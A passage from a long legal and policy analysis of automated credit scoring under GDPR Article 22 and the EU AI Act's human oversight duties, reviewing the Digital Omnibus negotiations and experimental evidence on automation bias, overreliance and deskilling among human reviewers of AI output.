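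The federal cabinet reacted quickly, adopting a bill in February 2024 that would have replaced section 31 with a new section 37a. The new section would have expressly permitted the calculation of scores as well as their use. In return, it would have barred scoring companies from using a person's address, social network data or bank account transactions, and required them to explain on request which criteria had shaped the person's score. The bill had not come to a final vote when a newly elected Bundestag took over in 2025, so it lapsed under German parliamentary practice. A government that wants section 37a has to introduce a new bill. Section 31 therefore remained in force, and the doubts about it were not resolved.

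### The dispute over "necessary"

Without a secure statute, lenders have a strong interest in the exception for contracts, which applies only if the automated decision is "necessary". The data protection authorities read that word narrowly. Under their guidelines, automation is not necessary if another effective method would achieve the same goal with less intrusion on people's privacy. They accept that an employer with tens of thousands of applications for one job may have to sift them automatically. A bank that receives 60 loan applications a day would find it harder to show that automation is necessary.

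In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to change this in a companion proposal to the Digital Omnibus on AI. The wording appears in the Council of the EU's *Comments from MS on Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026). Article 22 would set out when a decision "may be based solely on automated processing", instead of granting a right not to be subject to such decisions. The exception for contracts would apply "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means". For example, a bank could refuse loans automatically even if its staff could have reviewed the applications.

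The Commission justified the change by the need for legal certainty. There is a good argument for it, since a bank can nearly always hire people to read applications. If that possibility alone made automation unnecessary, the exception would cover almost nothing, which is presumably not what lawmakers intended when they put it into the GDPR. Applicants would also keep their right to human intervention after the decision. Barczentewicz (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, supports the reform and considers this change the Commission's most useful clarification of Article 22. His wider complaint is that data protection authorities interpret the GDPR so broadly that lawmakers have to settle such questions themselves.

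EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights organisations, objected that the proposal does more than clarify Article 22 and moves it away from being a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi is concerned that companies could more easily justify automated decisions as necessary for a contract. That seems right, because it is hard to see what "necessary" would still exclude. Every loan contract requires some decision about whether the applicant can repay. If it makes no difference that a person could make that decision, almost any lender meets the condition.

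Germany's position lay between the two. On 30 January 2026 the German government entered a scrutiny reservation, withholding its agreement while it examined the text. It wanted the wording to make clear that a company must choose the least intrusive of several equally effective automated solutions. It also feared that companies would misread the new phrase to mean that they no longer had to consider a human decision as a less intrusive option. On this view a human alternative still counts, but only if it works as well as the machine, which leaves room to disagree about what "equally effective" means. If a human check takes three days and costs 60 euros per file, while the system answers in a second for a few cents, a bank will say that the human check is not equally effective, but an applicant with an unusual income might say that only the human check is effective.

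The governments' position on changing Article 22 shifted back and forth in their early drafts. On 20 February 2026, Cyprus, which chaired the Council in the first half of that year, circulated the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026). It deleted the change to Article 22 and the recital explaining it. EDRi welcomed the deletion in its *Assessment of the first draft* and recommended that nobody reopen the matter.

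Cyprus reopened it within three months. In a draft of 21 May, the Council of the EU (2026) rewrote Article 22 again but returned to the "right not to be subject". The draft also corrected an error by the Commission, which had merged the article's first two paragraphs but left the right to human intervention tied to the second, which would no longer have existed. As Barczentewicz notes, the phrase about decisions that could be taken otherwise no longer appeared in the article, only in recital 38.

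That recital, in the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), is still quite favourable to lenders. A human's ability to take the decision "does not prevent the controller", the organisation responsible for the data, from automating it. Where several automated solutions are equally effective, the controller should choose the least intrusive one. This meets Germany's first wish but does not address its concern about human alternatives, because the recital compares automated solutions only with each other.

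Recitals guide the interpretation of a law but cannot override its articles. Because the article would leave "necessary" undefined, a judge would have good reason to consult the recital. If this wording became law, the Commission might get most of what it wanted. Barczentewicz is less confident because he expects the authorities to keep reading the exceptions narrowly. He also thinks the draft would give more power to the European Data Protection Board, in which the national authorities sit together, by having it specify criteria for decisions under Article 22. However, the current GDPR already gives the board a very similar task.

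The governments' position may have changed since the May draft. A compromise text, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), followed in June, and the Council will negotiate on the published text of its 21 October mandate, which may word Article 22 differently. White's account of the mandate covers the definition of personal data, AI training, cookies and the reporting of security incidents, but not Article 22. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the mandate. One of Germany's objections, raised in connection with the rules on cookies, was the lack of a prior impact assessment.

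The European Parliament has not yet taken a position on Article 22 or the rest of the proposal. Aura Salla of the centre-right European People's Party leads the work for the industry committee, and the Social Democrat Marina Kaljurand leads it for the civil liberties committee. Kaljurand has been openly sceptical of the reform, though her warning cited by Barczentewicz concerns the use of sensitive data to detect bias in AI systems. According to Rudl, Parliament should agree its position in February 2027, and only then can it start negotiating with the Council. Until a new law takes effect, the bank has to work with the present Article 22 and with authorities who ask whether an employee could have read the file.

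## What human oversight requires and how it differs from deciding

Whether Article 22 GDPR applies depends on how a particular loan application was handled. The AI Act's human oversight rules cover earlier steps, including how a supplier builds a system and whom a bank assigns to oversee it. They will apply to the loan score from December 2027, but they will not require a person to decide the woman's case.

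### What an overseer must be able to do

Article 14 binds the provider. The software company has to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, and has to deliver it in a form that enables the bank's overseers to do five things. In the consolidated text that the European Commission publishes, an overseer must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it well enough to notice anomalies and malfunctions (for instance, that it scores self-employed people unreliably);
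- remain aware of automation bias, particularly if the system supplies information or recommendations for human decisions;
- interpret the output correctly, so that nobody mistakes a score of 41 for a 41 percent chance of repayment;
- decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or halt it safely with a stop button or similar procedure.

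The provider must do all this only "as appropriate and proportionate", and the oversight measures must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of its use. The provider can build measures into the product, such as a screen that lists the main reasons for a score, and can also specify measures for the deployer to carry out, such as having a second employee check every score between 45 and 55.

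Article 14 requires that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias, but it does not limit how often they may give in to it. An employee who takes a half-hour course on automation bias and then follows a wrong score may well count as aware of it under the Act. Experiments can test whether such awareness helps people catch errors.

### Two people for one match

Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification. These systems identify people, typically at a distance and without their active involvement, by comparing their faces or other biometric data with a database. If a stadium lawfully uses such a system and a camera matches a visitor to a list of banned fans, the stadium may not act on the match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule doesn't cover a passport gate that only checks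 whether a traveller matches her own passport.

The two people will miss far fewer false matches if they check separately. If each misses one false match in five, and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only one in 25. If the second person sees that a colleague has already confirmed the match and goes along with it, they will still miss close to one in five.

EU or national law can waive the two-person rule as disproportionate for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. The authorities with the most obvious uses for the technology may therefore be exempt. A weaker safeguard remains when police search recorded footage for a suspect. Under Article 26, they may not base a decision with adverse legal effects solely on the system's output. Somebody has to do more than accept the match, but the article doesn't specify what.

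### What the deployer must add

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign human oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. This is meant to prevent situations where, for example, a bank could buy a system with an excellent override function but assign its oversight to a trainee who is afraid to use that function.

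This duty goes further than the weakened AI literacy duty. The Omnibus, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), did not change Articles 14 and 26. Once the high-risk rules apply, offering a course to the person who oversees the loan score will not be enough if she still doesn't understand the score.

Article 26 doesn't define competence, authority or support. Support could plausibly include enough time per file, and authority could mean that an employee may reverse a refusal without asking her manager. But deployers may organise their own resources when they carry out the provider's oversight measures. The article sets no minimum number of overseers, so a deployer could make one person responsible for 400 refusals a day without breaking any explicit limit.

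Deployers must also monitor the system in use, suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a risk as the Act defines it, and keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months. A bank fulfils the monitoring duty by complying with the internal governance rules of financial services law.

### Oversight without a decision, and a decision without oversight

Suppose the supplier of the loan system has done everything Article 14 requires. The system grants and refuses loans overnight, and in the morning two trained employees look through the results. They know the system's weaknesses and have learned about automation bias. They can open any file, see what lowered the score, reverse a refusal and stop the system. On an ordinary day they open 10 of 400 files, and the woman's file is not among them. The employees have all five abilities, but nobody has decided her case, so under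 Article 22 GDPR her refusal is still a solely automated decision.

Now suppose the bank requires an employee to approve every refusal, but the supplier's software shows her only a name, a score of 41 and a button marked "confirm". She can't change the result or see what produced the score, and the manual doesn't describe the system's typical errors. Although she approves every refusal, the system fails Article 14 because it doesn't enable her to understand it, interpret its output or override it.

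If the supplier built an override function and the bank switched it off, the product may comply, but the bank would breach Article 26 because its employee lacks authority.

A supervisor might object to the overnight system because oversight must match the risk, and refusing someone a loan is serious enough that a person should look at each file. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), tends to support this view in its guide to human oversight. For high-risk uses, it usually recommends that a person validate each action, even when there are many. It is reluctant to rely on review after the fact because harm to fundamental rights may be hard to reverse. But AESIA also acknowledges that people often cannot, or should not, intervene in every decision, and it lets the deployer choose the system's level of autonomy.

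The text of Article 14 favours the looser reading, because remote biometric identification is the only use for which it explicitly requires people to confirm each output before anyone acts on it. The requirement that oversight match the risk could still support case-by-case review in some uses, but a supervisor would have to argue that the particular risk calls for it.

### The right to an explanation

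Human oversight doesn't ensure that anyone looked at a particular person's file, so that person has good reason to ask what part the system played. The EU AI Act requires deployers to tell people when a system listed in Annex III makes decisions about them or helps to make them. Under Article 86, they can then demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

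The right applies if the deployer decided on the basis of the system's output, the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect, and the person considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. It applies whether or not an employee signed the decision. If the bank with the "confirm" button answered honestly, it would have to explain that the score determined the decision. But the bank has an obvious interest in overstating the employee's role, and the applicant can do little to check.

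Article 86 doesn't cover critical infrastructure systems, and EU or national law can make further exceptions. It also applies only where no other EU law provides the same right. A contribution published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, argues that the article's practical impact may be limited, partly because the GDPR already provides a right to an explanation. That is persuasive for solely automated decisions. The Consumer Credit Directive may also limit the article's effect on consumer loans. Article 86 should matter more where a person really made the decision, for instance when a recruiter rejected a job application after looking at an AI ranking.

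The Future of Life Institute's *Article 86* gives 2 August 2026 as the date the article takes effect, and the Omnibus did not change that date. But the right can have little effect until the high-risk classification rules apply.

### Calling a system mere support

These duties apply only to high-risk systems, so a supplier has a reason to argue that its product merely supports the people who make the decisions. The European Commission rejects the simplest version of this argument in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). Classification depends on whether the system's intended purpose falls under a use listed in Annex III, and human involvement doesn't change that purpose. A company that sells credit scores can't avoid the high-risk rules by writing in the manual that a person must make the final decision.

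Article 6(3) exempts some systems in Annex III uses on the grounds that they don't materially influence the outcome. To qualify, a system must meet at least one of four conditions, which the Commission wants authorities to read narrowly.

| Condition in Article 6(3) | Example that could qualify | Where the exemption ends |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Scoring or ranking, or marking documents as more or less useful |
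| Improving the result of completed human work | Flagging contradictions in a finished decision | Producing a materially different result |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them | Comparing completed eligibility checks for quality assurance | Proposing outcomes in live cases |
| Preparing an assessment | Giving an official the relevant legal provisions | Recommending an outcome or evaluating the specific case |

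The quality of human review affects how a pattern-detection system is classified. If such a system could lead an authority to replace or change a completed assessment, a person must first review the case properly. The Commission takes this to mean a meaningful and comprehensive review that also considers the information the original assessor had.

The exemption frees a provider and its customers from the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, so the system needs no override function or assigned overseer. People affected by decisions also lose the right under Article 86. The provider itself assesses whether the exemption applies, and must document its reasons, register the system in an EU database and show the assessment to the authorities on request. The authorities can overrule the assessment and can fine a provider that misclassified a system to get around the rules.

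The supplier of the loan score might try this by describing the score as supplementary information for the credit officer. That description would fail because the score evaluates a specific applicant, which goes beyond preparing an assessment. In addition, a system in an Annex III use that profiles people is always high-risk. Profiling has the same meaning here as in the GDPR, so it includes credit scoring.

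In one of the Commission's examples, a company uses AI to find departures from its usual recruitment decisions. This could qualify as pattern detection, but the system also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics, so it is profiling them and loses the exemption. Grouping people by age or height without drawing conclusions about them isn't necessarily profiling.

Calling a system "support" does little to keep it out of the high-risk category if it scores people, but the label may do more for tools that process the file. For example, a language model might condense a 60-page application for social benefits into one page for the official. Because it gives no score or recommendation, the provider could say that it only changes the format of the text. Yet the model has to leave out most of the file, and if it omits a letter about an illness in the family, the official may never weigh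 it. In the Commission's example, a tool that files visa documents is exempt only if it doesn't filter out or hide any of them. By that standard the summary tool looks high-risk, but a provider assessing its own product may well reach the other conclusion.

The Commission also tried to close some loopholes. A supplier might divide a system into separate modules for extracting data, comparing cases and drafting the letter, each harmless by itself. If their joint output materially influences decisions about individuals, the modules count as one system, and the same applies to AI agents that work together. The Commission also considers it insufficient for a general-purpose assistant's terms of service to ban high-risk uses if the provider's sales material promotes them. A bank that takes an assistant not classified as high-risk and repurposes it to assess borrowers can itself become the provider,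 with all of a provider's duties.

These positions are provisional. The European Commission published the draft guidelines on 19 May 2026. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), the consultation ended on 23 July, a month later than first planned, and the Commission intended to adopt the final version by the end of the year. It had apparently not done so by early December. Even the final guidelines will not be binding, since only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. They also cover only classification, and the Commission has yet to issue separate guidelines on the requirements, including human oversight.

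### From a legal duty to a technical one

Article 14 doesn't specify how a stop function should work or how much explanation the screen should show. Harmonised standards are supposed to supply these details. If a high-risk system conforms to a standard published in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that it meets the corresponding requirements. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had completed one harmonised standard, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, since updated).

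The draft standard prEN 18229-1 used to cover human oversight along with logging and transparency. ISS, the Serbian standards institute, lists that version, whose comment period closed in November 2024. The standards bodies have since split the draft. Part 1 now covers only logging and remains unpublished as a standard, according to iTeh Standards' *AI trustworthiness framework*. Human oversight has moved to Part 3, prEN 18229-3, which the German standards institute published as a draft on 7 August 2026, with comments due by 7 October (DIN, *AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026). Because Part 3 is still a draft, providers who follow it are not presumed to comply.

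DIN describes Part 3 as a cross-sector document mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. Such a standard can require a working override, but it is less suited to determining how many loan files an employee can properly review in an hour.

AESIA's guide is more concrete, though it isn't binding either. The agency developed it in Spain's pilot sandbox, a programme in which companies try out the AI Act's requirements with help from the authorities. The guide works through two invented systems, one that proposes insulin doses and one that proposes amounts of financial aid for families.

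One of its measures is a *forced-error mode*, in which the system deliberately produces some wrong outputs to test the people who will use it. For example, the insulin system might propose an unsuitable dose based on abnormal blood values, and the doctor has to notice, mark the proposal as wrong and enter the correct dose. AESIA would allow this mode only in test environments, because a planted error in live operation could harm a patient.

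AESIA also wants the system to record, for each case, the action it proposed or carried out and the action the responsible person finally took. A bank could use these records to calculate how often its staff depart from the score, but that rate alone doesn't show whether they catch errors. Forced errors can test this, because the bank knows which outputs are wrong. If it plants 20 false scores among 200 test files and an employee finds 4, it can hardly present her signature as evidence of careful review. Finding 18 would be more reassuring, although people who know they are being tested probably read more carefully than they do on a busy workday.

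The guide's other measures are more conventional. The provider should supply an interface that both technical and non-technical staff can understand, and the system should be able to provide families with a plain-language explanation of why it turned them down and what would have changed the result. Training should end with a test of what people have learned. Whoever oversees the system must be able to deactivate it immediately, and AESIA mentions a continuity plan for resuming work afterwards. Without such a plan, stopping the loan system would also stop the bank's lending, so most people would hesitate to do it.

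### What an inspector could check

For many of these requirements, an inspector can check one part in the product itself but can see the other only where people use the product. The table divides the duties in Articles 14 and 26 this way.

| Requirement | In the product | At the workplace |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Understanding the system | Documented limits and error rates | Whether overseers know them |
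| Awareness of automation bias | Warnings, a forced-error mode | Whether people catch planted errors |
| Interpreting the output | Reasons shown with the score | Whether people read them correctly |
| Overriding | A function that changes the result | Whether staff may use it, have time to, and face no penalty |
| Stopping | A halt that leaves the system in a safe state | Who may trigger it, and what happens to open cases |
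| Two-person verification | A lock until two people confirm | Whether the second person checked separately |
| Competence, training, authority and support | Almost nothing | Nearly everything |

An inspector can test the override function in an afternoon with a copy of the software. To learn whether employees are free to override the system, she would have to talk to them, check their targets and compare the scores with the final decisions over several months. The system's logs could help with that comparison only if they record what the employee did as well as what the system proposed. Unless another law sets a different period, the bank may delete the logs after six months, possibly before a rejected applicant has complained.

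## Whether people correct the errors of AI systems

Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act can ensure that a competent person oversees a system and is able to override it, but they can't ensure that she overrides the right outputs. To test whether people do, researchers can run experiments in which they know which outputs are wrong.

### Hiring and lending with a biased adviser

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, ran an experiment on lending and hiring, two of the Act's high-risk uses. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Germany and Italy chose whom to lend to or hire. The applicants were 528 members of the public who had done a five-minute adding test and played a game in which they received a loan, saw it triple and decided how much to pay back.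 Bankers earned more if their applicants had repaid more, and recruiters earned more if their applicants had solved more sums. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants, described by gender, age, nationality, education, income and an interview score.

About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third received recommendations from a "fair" AI that did not use gender or nationality. The rest received them from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men strongly and Germans to a lesser degree. The researchers told this last group that relying on the system could lead them to discriminate.

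The professionals followed the generic AI as often as the fair one, and they didn't follow either very much. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent expected by chance.

The advice still changed who was chosen. Without AI, the professionals tended to favour women and Germans. With the fair AI, the preference for women disappeared but the bias against Italians remained. The generic AI made Italians less likely to be chosen. Its effect on women is less certain. The conference paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, reports that it turned the advantage for women into discrimination against them, while the longer report finds this reversal mainly among male professionals.

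Human oversight diluted the generic AI's strong preference for men, because the professionals disregarded much of its advice. But they disregarded the fair AI's advice just as much. If they had been correcting errors, they would have disregarded the generic AI's advice more often.

The professionals also earned less by overriding the AI. Bankers with the generic AI earned about 110 points per loan and would have earned 120 by following it. This gap probably overstates the AI's advantage, because the researchers had trained it on the same applicants whom the professionals were choosing between. The task was also artificial, since a real recruiter who disagrees with a ranking has more information than six characteristics. In later interviews, participants said they were better than AI at judging particular cases. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override it, and most put their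 employer's interests before their own view of fairness.

### Following wrong advice

In other experiments, people deferred to AI far more. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists sort 50 mammograms into the standard categories of suspicion, with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists chose the right category in about 80 percent of cases when the suggestion was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists chose it in 82 percent of cases when the suggestion was right and 46 percent when it was wrong.

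Experience seemed to protect readers better in a smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both times. With so few readers, this is weak evidence that AI errors don't mislead experts, especially since they did mislead Dratsch's experts. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) treats simulated reading sessions like these as signals that need further testing, because they don't show how doctors behave in practice.

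The results of recruitment experiments also differ. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Kyra Wilson and colleagues (2025) had 528 people choose between job candidates with or without simulated AI advice. People chose candidates of different ethnic groups at equal rates when they had no AI advice or neutral advice. When the AI favoured one group, they followed it up to 90 percent of the time, far above the 55 percent in the Joint Research Centre's experiment. The warning about discrimination can't explain the whole gap, because the professionals in that experiment ignored the fair AI as well.

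Language models can make errors harder to correct because they can present a wrong answer with what looks like evidence for it. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 physicians in dermatology 16 questions each. The physicians first answered alone. They then saw a language model's answer with its cited sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. They corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

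When the model was wrong and the physician had been right, she kept her right answer in only 8 of 23 cases if she thought a citation supported the model, compared with 23 of 25 if she didn't. These numbers are small, and the questions with convincing citations may simply have been harder. Still, the physicians were checking the evidence, as a careful reviewer should, and they seem to have gone wrong because it looked good. More time per file might not have helped them.

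### Overruling right advice

If the employee overrides a correct loan score, her review makes the decision worse. When physicians in the dermatology study started with a wrong answer and the model showed the correct one, they adopted it in 64 percent of cases and stayed wrong in the rest.

People kept to their own judgements more often in the ten sets of decisions that Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) analysed in *Beyond AI advice*, on tasks ranging from diagnosing skin cancer to recognising deepfakes. When the AI was right and a person had first given a different answer, the person switched to the AI's answer only 34 percent of the time. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a similar result from a 2023 study by Agarwal and colleagues, in which AI predictions did not improve radiologists' average performance because the radiologists gave them too little weight.

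Access to a much better AI system doesn't guarantee a better decision either. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76 percent on diagnostic reasoning and doctors without it scored 74 percent, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. The model is now old, and a doctor might trust a newer one more, but she would then also be more likely to follow its mistakes.

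An authority that judges its reviewers by how often they depart from the system would give high marks to people who overrule right advice.

### Following advice selectively

Reviewers can also accept only the advice that suits them. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, tested for this in three Dutch experiments on decisions about teachers' contracts. In all three, participants were no more likely to follow an algorithm than a human expert who gave the same advice. In the second, which had 904 participants, they were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about the teacher's group, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert.

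That pattern did not appear in the third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants. The experiment took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities had wrongly pursued thousands of parents for fraud, partly with the help of a discriminatory algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, selective reliance can be reduced, although it isn't clear how long the effect of a scandal lasts.

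The Joint Research Centre's team also concluded that professionals overrode the AI partly to suit their own preferences. Those preferences influenced decisions about as strongly without AI as with it, so the advice did not strengthen people's biases, which some researchers had feared it would. But having people review the fair AI's recommendations brought those biases back into the outcome.

### Losing the skill to judge

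Reviewers need to be able to judge a case without the AI, and they may lose that ability if they always work with it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced software to mark possible growths on the screen during bowel examinations. It compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of 795 examinations before the introduction and in 22.4 percent of 648 after it.

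The researchers did not randomly choose which doctors became used to AI, so something else may have changed at the same time. For example, the patients in the later period were slightly younger, and adenomas are less common in younger people. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), still warned against concluding that AI alone had caused the drop.

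A later Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 percent of examinations before using AI and 27.2 percent afterwards, not a significant change. Inexperienced doctors improved while they had the AI, but didn't clearly keep the gain.

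This makes a general claim about deskilling hard to defend, though it doesn't quite contradict the Polish result. The Norwegian measure leaves out growths smaller than 5 millimetres, and in an earlier trial that Sánchez describes, much of the software's benefit came from adenomas of 5 millimetres or less. If doctors become careless mainly about small growths, the Norwegian results would not show it.

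Both studies lasted months or a few years and involved doctors who had learned to work without AI. They can't show what happens to a loan officer who has never assessed an application without seeing a score. She has no earlier skill to lose, but she may never learn to assess applications on her own.

### Ben Green's case against oversight rules

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and argued that such failures undermine the whole approach. He argued that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them, and that because the policies assume they can, an authority may introduce a flawed or controversial system and point to the human reviewer as the safeguard. The rule then makes the system look legitimate without fixing it, and leaves the official in what Elish called the moral crumple zone.

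Green wanted to shift the burden of proof to the authority. Before using an algorithm in a decision, the authority would have to justify using one at all and present evidence that the planned form of human oversight works. The public would then have a democratic say on whether to accept the justification.

His first objection is too sweeping if applied to all reviewers. The dermatologists rejected nearly every wrong answer that lacked convincing citations, and they were more accurate than they had been alone. The objection is more convincing as a warning against assuming that review works where nobody has tested it. The second objection concerns how institutions behave, so experiments on individual reviewers can't confirm or refute it. It also applies less to the AI Act than to a rule that requires only a human signature, since the Act separately requires providers of high-risk systems to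 examine their data for bias. But Article 14 doesn't expressly require anyone to show that overseers catch errors, which is the evidence Green wanted.

One of Sánchez's examples supports Green's preference for checks on the system itself. Hospitals were using a model to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Outside researchers tested the model, and it scored 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Routine use had not revealed the problem. A doctor may notice that one prediction contradicts what she sees at the bedside, but she can hardly tell from individual patients that the model ranks thousands of them badly.

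### Whether the proposed remedies work

Defenders of human review reply that Green's evidence comes from badly designed review. They propose training reviewers better, requiring them to give reasons before approving an output, and having them judge the case independently before they see the AI's answer.

The evidence on training is discouraging so far. In a trial that Sánchez includes, physicians trained in AI literacy still made more mistakes when a language model gave them wrong advice. This shows that a course is not enough to make someone a reliable check on an AI system. Since all the physicians had been trained, the trial can't show whether untrained physicians would have done even worse.

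The AI's own explanations have a mixed record. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. The dermatology study suggests that convincing sources can make matters worse when the AI's answer is wrong.

Requiring people to give reasons before they approve an AI's output remains largely untested. The German Ethics Council proposes a reversed duty to give reasons, while Gaudeul and colleagues propose the opposite, that users should be able to justify overriding the AI. Neither proposal comes with a test. The closest evidence comes from older studies. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Linda Skitka and colleagues found that people in a simulated flight task made fewer automation errors when they had to answer for their overall performance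 or their accuracy. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca and colleagues made people pause or decide for themselves before they saw the AI's advice. This reduced overreliance, but people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, so an employer would probably have to impose such a design against the wishes of staff.

An *independent first judgment* has the best evidence behind it, though not for the purpose its supporters usually have in mind. Answering first is not enough to make people keep their right answers when the model is wrong. The dermatologists all answered first and still gave up 17 of 48 right answers in such cases. AI can also help when people don't answer first. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, tested a language model that gave its opinion either before or after the doctor's. According to *AI Consilium*, doctors did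 better with both versions than with conventional resources.

Berger and colleagues examined a stricter procedure, in which a person and an AI judge the case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. Otherwise, a second person decides without having seen the AI's answer. The researchers simulated this by recombining more than 41,000 decisions from the ten data sets, and did not run a live trial. On average, the procedure was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than showing people the AI's advice. The table gives the share of disagreements that ended with the right answer.

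| Who was right at first | Person sees the AI's advice | Second person breaks the tie |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The AI | 34% | 71% |
| The person | 80% | 47% |

The procedure was more accurate overall because the AI was right in 77 percent of all cases. When the AI was wrong, the procedure was about 12 percentage points less accurate than ordinary advice. Cases that mislead the AI probably also mislead many people, so the second person often repeats its mistake. The procedure mainly stops people from overruling the AI when it is right, which is a problem for anyone who wants human review to catch AI errors. It also needs a second person in 22 to 49 percent of cases, depending on the task, which would be a noticeable burden for an authority handling 400 files a day.

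### When the AI is better alone

If the AI makes fewer mistakes than the people who review it, letting them make the final decision may lower accuracy. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments to test this. In more than 95 percent of the human-AI systems studied, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input.

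On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better. This shortfall was small, at 0.23 standard deviations. Where the AI was better than people, adding a person lowered performance to 0.54 standard deviations below that of the AI alone, but where people were better, the combination did 0.46 standard deviations better than people alone.

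Two tasks from one of the experiments show the split. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 percent of the time and the AI 73 percent, but together they reached only 69 percent. In classifying birds, people were right 81 percent of the time and the AI 73 percent, and together they reached 90 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust the AI. If so, human review works worst on tasks where the AI most outperforms people.

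The pattern has held since the arrival of generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and combine 420 newer papers. People with AI again did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than the better of people alone and AI alone. Results were better where people and AI handled different parts of a task, which fits the idea that a person should judge what the AI can't rather than repeat its work. The researchers regard this last finding as exploratory.

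These averages are evidence against any general claim that a human final decision makes outcomes more accurate, but they don't show that a particular office should remove its reviewers. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons in the newer analysis included the AI alone, and the experiments varied enormously. To decide that, an office would have to compare its own staff, its system and the two together on the same cases. If its officials make the system's decisions worse, the office can no longer defend the review as a way of catching errors.

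Judging whether people correct an AI system's errors requires an agreed right answer, which many of the fields where policymakers demand human decisions lack. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that overseers are also supposed to protect fundamental rights, and that EU discrimination law depends more on context than on statistics. It is hard to establish that automation bias distorted a decision without knowing what the unbiased decision would have been. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, the generic AI picked more profitable applicants than the fair one, partly by using gender and nationality. A banker who rejected its advice for that reason would have counted as less accurate. The arguments for human decisions based on dignity and responsibility also don't depend on error rates.

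The bank has trouble determining even who would repay a loan. It can count the borrowers who defaulted after an employee overrode a low score and lent to them. But if the employee follows the score of 41 and refuses the woman a loan of 15,000 euros, the bank never finds out whether the woman would have repaid it.

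## Why the requirement has to be specified for each application

A policy requiring people to make the final decision could cover both loan scoring and emergency braking, but nobody could carry it out the same way for both. A driver usually knows within seconds whether her car braked for a child or a plastic bag, while a bank that has refused a loan can't tell that quickly whether the refusal was right.

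### Four applications compared

What a person can contribute depends largely on the features in the first column of this table.

| | Emergency braking | Benefit fraud alert | Drafted letter | AI agent |
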